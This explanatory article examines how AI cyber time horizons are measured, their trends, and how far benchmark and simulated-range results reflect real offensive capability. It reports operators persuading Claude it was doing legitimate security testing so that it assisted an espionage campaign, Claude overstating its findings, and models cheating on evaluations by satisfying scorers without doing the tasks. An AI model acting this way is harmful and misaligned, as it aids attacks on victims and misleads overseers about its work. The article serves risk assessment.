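# AI cyber time horizons and real offensive cyber capability

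## What is a cyber time horizon, and how firm are the published trends?

A cyber time horizon is the length of hacking task that an AI model can complete on its own at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates that the horizon of the best models has been doubling every few months. Other researchers found similar rates in their own tests.

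People disagree about how well this growth reflects models' ability to carry out real intrusions. Some think the trend is a fair guide because models come closer to doing a professional attacker's work as they finish longer tasks. Others think it overstates real capability because the test tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and leave out anyone defending the target. It could also understate real capability, since testers cut the models off early and give them fairly simple tools. Much of the disagreement is about how researchers calculate the time horizon.

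The tests consist largely of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, hacking puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden piece of text. AISI's suite has 96 such tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and they cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking cryptography. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the hardest call for ten years of experience or more. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers put it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps. They also set a token budget, which caps the text the model may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

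### From timed experts to a doubling time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the method in March 2025 for software tasks, and the cyber studies borrow it. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that suits quantities differing by multiples (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

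Next come the models. METR launches six independent runs per task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h / t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. METR chooses h and β so that the curve matches the passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β), so a larger slope β means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

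A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. If p is 0.8, then exp(−β · log2(h / t)) must equal 1/4. Taking natural logarithms gives log2(h / t) = ln 4 / β, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · 2^(−ln 4 / β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, or 192 minutes, and take β = 0.6 for illustration. Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the exponent is about −2.31, and the 80% horizon is 192 × 2^−2.31, or about 39 minutes. With a β of 1, it would be about 73 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability, and one study's 50% figure can't be meaningfully compared with another's 80% figure without the slope. A model can also succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon. With β at 0.6, this one still has about a 24% chance on a twelve-hour task.

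To get a trend, METR repeats the exercise for the leading models and plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on that plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is observed rather than built into the method.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long the model works. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every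 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not have fixed many of the failures.

The human times in the comparison come from METR contractors who start each task without prior context. METR thinks these times are probably longer than a professional who does the same work every day would need. This may matter less for hacking than for office work, since an intruder usually starts out unfamiliar with the network too.

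### What the cyber studies found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so growth may have been faster. These figures are consistent, since doubling every eight months for 30 months multiplies the horizon by about 13, enough to raise it from five minutes to a little over an hour. But the underlying task lengths were estimated by experts rather than timed.

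An earlier study found faster growth but much shorter horizons. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks that would take an expert an estimated half a second to 25 hours. The horizon was doubling about every five months, but the best models of mid-2025 reached a 50% success rate only on six-minute tasks. AISI's figure for about the same date is at least ten times as long. At Peters's growth rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly 17 months.

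Differences in setup and in human completion times can easily produce a gap of that size. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot evaluation among the limitations of the first study, and a test that allows no retries or corrections will give a shorter horizon than one that does. The human times may matter more. In comments under the LessWrong version of the study, Peters agreed with a reader that the completion times in Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, were hard to compare with other human times. Peters had used them as the main basis for estimating human times on other CTF tasks, and thought this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so far below METR's software figures.

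If this kind of error makes every human time too short by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. This is a good reason to trust the growth rates more than the absolute hours. But the growth rates are also distorted if the error varies with task length. For example, if estimators overstate the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the newest models' horizons are inflated the most, and the estimated doubling time is too short.

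To get better human data, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research advertised in early 2026 for security professionals to supply real completion times for pay, in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. Ten professionals took part in the resulting study, which drew on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the study, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 30 seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, the equivalent task length was about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

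GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised to ten million tokens. The Lyptus researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. However, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, describes the larger-budget run as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed. This can only raise the score, because the model keeps its passes and gets another try at its failures. Some of the increase may therefore come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. I don't expect that share to be large, because models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, but the reported figures do not separate the two effects.

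AISI's next estimate showed much faster growth than its first. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. AISI calculated this in February, by which time it had timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and had expert estimates for the rest. It gave every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

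Part of the drop from eight months to 4.7 could come from the choice of starting date, since a line that begins in late 2024 leaves out the slower years before. But the Lyptus data suggest that the acceleration is real, because the doubling time on a single set of tasks is much shorter for recent models than for the whole period. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's software results. This is further evidence of acceleration, though it would be stronger if METR had tested a wholly different kind of skill on different models.

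Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the 4.7-month trend line. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Running out of hard tasks

AISI could not settle that question with the tasks it had. Its longest task would take a person an estimated 12 hours, only six tasks would take eight hours or more, and AISI had few timed human baselines for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token cap.

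The fit estimates the horizon h from where a model's successes give way to failures. If a model hardly ever fails, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100, and the upper error bound becomes very large. METR has the same problem with software tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

AISI says that without its token cap, models succeed too often for horizons to be calculated. But the resulting estimates depend heavily on the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, found that the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task grew with the time the task took a human, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens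 lifted the estimated 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The higher figure is uncertain because it exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for its tasks in May. But a larger token budget clearly raises the estimate. It also steepens the trend, which for models released over the preceding year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI reported that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. That is far less than a day of expert labour, so an attacker with a worthwhile target would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million. This is a good reason to think the published trend understates capability, at least for tasks of the kind AISI uses.

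These figures also describe an older frontier. AISI was reporting on the behaviour of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) observed that many comparisons with humans stop being useful as models get very good. If a model beats people at every level of spending, there is no crossing point to report. One measure that remains useful is what a human would charge for a fixed result, divided by what the model costs to produce it.

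### Errors in the curve and the human times

AISI tested whether its 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check doesn't test the effects of the tasks, the human times or the token cap, which are larger worries.

METR has published more than AISI about such errors, and its work on software tasks gives a fair idea of how large they are. Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR moved to a larger task suite,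 its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

The shape of the fitted curve can also produce counterintuitive results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which extends it further into long task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

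Human task times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fell within about a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the correction is. AISI relies on estimates for more of its tasks than METR does, so its absolute figures are probably at least as uncertain.

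Most of these corrections would shorten the newest models' 50% horizons, but they look modest next to the effect of the token budget. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three and a half months of growth, whereas the jump from two hours to 14 hours adds about 13 months.

Another objection is that doublings may not all represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth. If cyber tasks behave in the same way, which their study did not test, the recent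 doublings in AISI's record represent more progress than some of the early ones.

Cheating is another source of error because it lengthens the measured horizon when testers miss it. METR checks its runs for cases where a model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What the rate does to a forecast

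Small differences in the doubling time compound quickly. Over 24 months, a horizon grows 8-fold if it doubles every eight months, about 19-fold at the 5.7 months Lyptus found for recent models, and about 34-fold at 4.7 months. Even AISI's narrow leave-one-out range gives about 58-fold growth at 4.1 months and 28-fold at 5.0 months.

AISI warns that its exponential fit is not a prediction, and projections based on it have already changed substantially. A one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in two years at the rate AISI published in December 2025, and to 34 hours at the rate it published five months later.

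## Does success on separate tasks carry over to whole attacks?

Researchers measure time horizons on tasks with a clear goal and a known solution. A real intrusion is a chain of many steps, and the intruder has to work out what they are. A model could do well on each kind of step and still rarely finish. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time and cannot retry. It would complete about 3% of its attacks, since 0.9^32 is about 0.03. At 98% per step, it would complete about half. Real intruders can often retry a failed step, which raises their chance of finishing, but a failed attempt can alert the network's defenders.

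CTF tasks leave most of this out. Their designers make sure a solution exists, and clumsy attempts carry no penalty. Scores could therefore keep rising while AI models remained mostly unable to break into defended networks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) provides some support for this worry. METR scored its software tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. The tasks averaged only about three of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. Breaking into a guarded network involves many of these factors, so a horizon measured on CTF tasks probably overstates the length of intrusion a model can complete.

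METR also found that models were improving at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. If that holds for hacking, messiness delays when models reach a given capability but doesn't slow their improvement. For example, if whole attacks were as hard for models as separate tasks four times as long, the delay would be two doublings, or a little over nine months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

Another criticism is that many tests measure the wrong stages of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that testers should concentrate on bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most and where AI could cut that cost. To find them, the researchers used more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, to draw up seven typical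 attack chains that run from reconnaissance through first access to the attacker's final goal.

The model that scores higher on a test of reconnaissance may be less useful in a whole attack. An attack might take 100 hours of skilled work, including ten on reconnaissance and 60 on avoiding detection. A model that did all the reconnaissance would save ten hours, while one that halved the work of avoiding detection would save 30.

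The DeepMind researchers wrote 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack. They thought earlier tests had neglected evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access once inside). They concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own. Newer models have made that finding out of date, but the argument about bottlenecks still applies. Its main weakness is that it relies on data about where attackers had already tried AI, which could be a poor guide to where much stronger models will help.

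### Real software, a live network and novice users

Benchmark builders have tried to make their tests more like professional work. Zhang and colleagues (2024) built Cybench from 40 tasks used in professional-level CTF competitions, and presented it as a way to measure the risks of language models as well as their capabilities. CyberGym (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is less like a set of puzzles. It uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. A model receives a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym can reasonably be called realistic in its choice of software, but triggering a known flaw is much less than taking over a network.

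*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones, Jasper et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on finding weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built, came second overall. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Most of the professionals did better than the existing agents, so the scaffold made a large difference.

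This is much better evidence than a CTF score, because nobody had arranged the network to be solvable. But the test measured how well agents find and demonstrate weaknesses, not whether they can complete an intrusion unnoticed. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved activity they would otherwise have stopped.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied uplift, meaning how much better people perform with AI than without it. In its first study, people attempted CTF challenges with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The uplift was not statistically significant. Participants, including those with some security background, almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work.

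In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with hung processes.

RAND had changed several things at once, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The models were newer, they could run commands themselves instead of advising a person, and the person was barely involved. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on the first study as a guide to what novices can do now. Sperisen and colleagues go further and consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled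 people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for neglected, unmonitored systems, which most closely resemble the challenges.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack, are the most direct test of the objection. In December 2025, AISI reported early results for the first three of nine flags in one range, where each flag marks a stage of the attack. Models were getting better at the easiest flag, but success rates on the second and third remained low. Because AISI showed performance on each flag in isolation, the low rates meant that models were failing at individual stages. They were little evidence of whether models could link stages together, so they supported the objection less than they seemed to.

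The first complete attack came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

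The same version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. Its success rate was lower on the whole attack, but that attack is 20 hours long, and the time horizon method already predicts lower success on longer tasks. In a rough calculation, the example model from the previous section, with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.6, would have about a 17% chance of completing a 20-hour task. It would then have about a 16% chance (0.83^10) of failing all of ten independent runs. Lyptus put Opus 4.6's horizon at about three hours, so its ten failures on The Last Ones could not refute the time horizon curve.

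OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fits less well. Lyptus gave it a 10.5-hour horizon with a ten-million-token budget, which implies a 36% chance of completing a 20-hour task. At that rate, ten independent runs would all fail only about 1% of the time, but AISI gave the model at least ten runs with that budget or more, and it never finished the attack. Whole attacks might therefore be harder than separate tasks of the same length.

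It is a weak sign, though. The Lyptus figure includes a second attempt at failed tasks, and the 20 hours is an estimate. Lyptus and AISI also used different tasks. Their token budgets match but are not strictly comparable, because a fixed budget leaves fewer tokens for each step of a longer attack. Repeated runs of one task are also not fully independent, so ten failures on one range are much weaker evidence than failures on ten different ranges.

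In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had got stuck in its ordinary office systems, so that failure showed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

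The chain from the start of this section shows how whole attacks can go from rare to routine quite suddenly. With 32 steps and no retries, the completion rate rises from 30% to 60% when the success rate on each step rises from about 96% to 98%, an improvement that would barely change scores on a CTF suite.

Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. They simulated small networks with weak defences, and the attacker started with a foothold inside the network. They had no active defenders (people or systems that respond to an attack while it happens), and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off security alerts.

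### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test removed the planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to see whether models could find a way through a company network that its designers had tried to secure. The range, called Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines.

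The models had to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

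Zorz reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The GPT-6 Astra medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate as low as 78% would still succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. But the result is very different from three in ten on a weakly defended network eight months earlier.

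AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The advance is hard to place on the time horizon scale because AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that the time spent building the range doesn't show how long human attackers would need to solve it.

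AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges. This largely answers the complaint that test scores reflect only the use of known techniques on solvable puzzles. Linking many steps together also no longer looks like a major obstacle for the best models.

The result is less informative about how well models can gain first access, because a router configuration error let them reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start. The models still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have been effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

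The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services or real users. Most organisations now depend on cloud services, so this is an unusual target. A larger network takes more exploring but also offers more ways in, so this target isn't clearly an easier one. Two other conditions probably helped the models. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

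AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled throughout. This doesn't weaken the result as a measure of what the models can do, but ordinary users of the public versions could not expect the same help.

The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic security software, but nobody was investigating alerts or shutting the intruder out. The median runs lasted 15 and 43 hours, which would give a competent security team considerable time to notice the intrusion. The same runs might well go undetected on a neglected network, and the test can't measure how often such runs would be detected in practice.

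### OpenAI's ratings and the problem of detection

OpenAI's own assessments moved from CTF scores towards evidence of this kind over the same year. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that success on CTF challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was therefore planning as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. CTF scores can't establish either ability, but they were a reasonable basis for a precaution.

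OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, and then said, citing preliminary evaluations, that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the forthcoming Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. A model qualifies for this rating if it can develop working exploits for zero-days (vulnerabilities with no fix yet) in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

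The September rating rested on much more than CTF scores. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit development, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts also observed it developing working exploits for unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

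Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November. AISI regards the Zero Energy result as support for that rating, particularly for the ability to carry out whole attacks. Such support is valuable because a developer's rating of its own model otherwise depends heavily on the developer's judgement.

Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This need not contradict AISI or OpenAI, since the three tested different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Without an agreed meaning, the word is also a poor guide to which real organisations are at risk.

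Irregular's results also bear on the bottleneck that DeepMind had identified. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of Irregular's simulated network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94%, but on evasion they scored 52% and 51%. The two models had opposite results on Zero Energy, which was unmonitored. Against a well-monitored network, GPT-6 Astra's advantage could therefore be much smaller than AISI's result suggests.

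## Do real vulnerabilities and real attacks show the same growth?

The evidence from outside the test ranges consists of flaws that AI models find in real software, intrusions in which AI did much of the work, and attackers' everyday use of AI. None of it gives a doubling time to compare with AISI's 4.7 months. The number of flaws found depends on how much people spend on looking as well as on how good the models are. A successful intrusion proves that a model could do at least that much, on one target, with whatever help its operators gave. Everyday use shows what attackers find worth doing with AI, which may be well short of what the models can do.

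### Flaws in real software

In late 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced 20 more flaws, each of which the agent had found and reproduced by itself. A human expert checked the reports before Google sent them out.

That same month, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The entrants' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones. In June 2025, the security start-up XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of flaws. Its system had produced about 1,060 reports, which staff reviewed before submitting them.

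These counts don't form a trend because they mix planted flaws, confirmed flaws and submissions awaiting judgement. The Google and XBOW totals also come from systems working with human reviewers.

The numbers became much larger in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, contained 271 fixes that came from Mythos, according to *Myths in R2Land* (2026) by the open-source developer pancake.

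### How large a jump was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. An attacker needs to do both, for example by discovering that a program can write past the end of a block of memory and then turning that error into a way to run their own code.

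Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. Some of the newer benchmarks use real flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and scores a model on how many of 16 capabilities it gains from each. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. In both, the model starts with a description of the flaw.

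The best models' scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

At AISI's doubling time, seven months corresponds to a time horizon 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts (interval 1.6 to 6.8). This agrees with AISI's finding that both models were above its trend line, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch's index includes AISI's own CTF tasks and ranges, as well as some of Lyptus's results. But much of the jump came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the index adds new evidence.

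Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch attributed this partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview, whose capabilities were close to GPT-5.5's, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or 3.6 times the baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing, and searching 3.6 times as much with an older model might have produced much of the same rise.

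Epoch also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large codebase, so the claim only partly supports the view that older models could have found the flaws.

Curl, a program for transferring data, was a harder test because people and other AI tools had already searched it heavily for flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. This fits Epoch's conclusion that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But testing a model on a program with few flaws left can't show whether the model is good or excellent at finding them.

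Experience with radare2, a reverse-engineering toolkit, suggests the opposite. Its maintainer, pancake, had already fixed everything that an OpenAI scanning programme found early in 2026. In the autumn, Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects produced 372 more reports, and pancake spotted no false positives among them. Pancake credits much of this result to the software around the model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the model's skill.

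Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. The model can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, which saves human reviewers time.

The Glasswing totals are hard to interpret for other reasons. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's published record. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the free scanner.

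Rejections and withdrawals count against the accuracy of the findings, but the number of fixes is poor evidence about the model because it depends heavily on how much time maintainers have. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix don't appear in the record. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing of Mythos also revealed flaws in those systems, which are unlikely to appear in the record either.

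Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Google found the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, so they are not mainly trivial.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known intrusion case. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets, persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and approved major steps such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

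In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, from the first scan to exploring the victim's internal systems, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. These are Claude's running times, not a time horizon. The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the work. It doesn't measure how hard that work was or whether the attacks would have succeeded without the operators' share.

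Claude also frequently overstated its findings. It claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. CTF scores largely don't reflect this problem, because the scoring program rejects wrong answers. During a real intrusion, a model that can't tell whether a step has worked may waste hours or be detected.

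Many security researchers were sceptical of the report and complained that it contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Outsiders had little to check, and the only account came from Anthropic, which sells the model involved. That is a good reason to treat the 80–90% figure as an estimate by an interested party, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic also disclosed that its own safeguards had let the attackers get started.

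Critics also pointed out that the group had relied on common, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged this, but argued that the advance was having an AI model coordinate them. That reply is reasonable, since running ordinary tools for hours against live networks is a large part of an intruder's work, but the campaign is little evidence that Claude could develop advanced exploits.

### More cases in 2026

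Later evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports the details of that campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes technical indicators for several new cases. Anthropic found that the 2025 group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists.

One case has some outside support. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage compromised companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in its own report in July. But Anthropic is still the main source for how much of the work Claude did.

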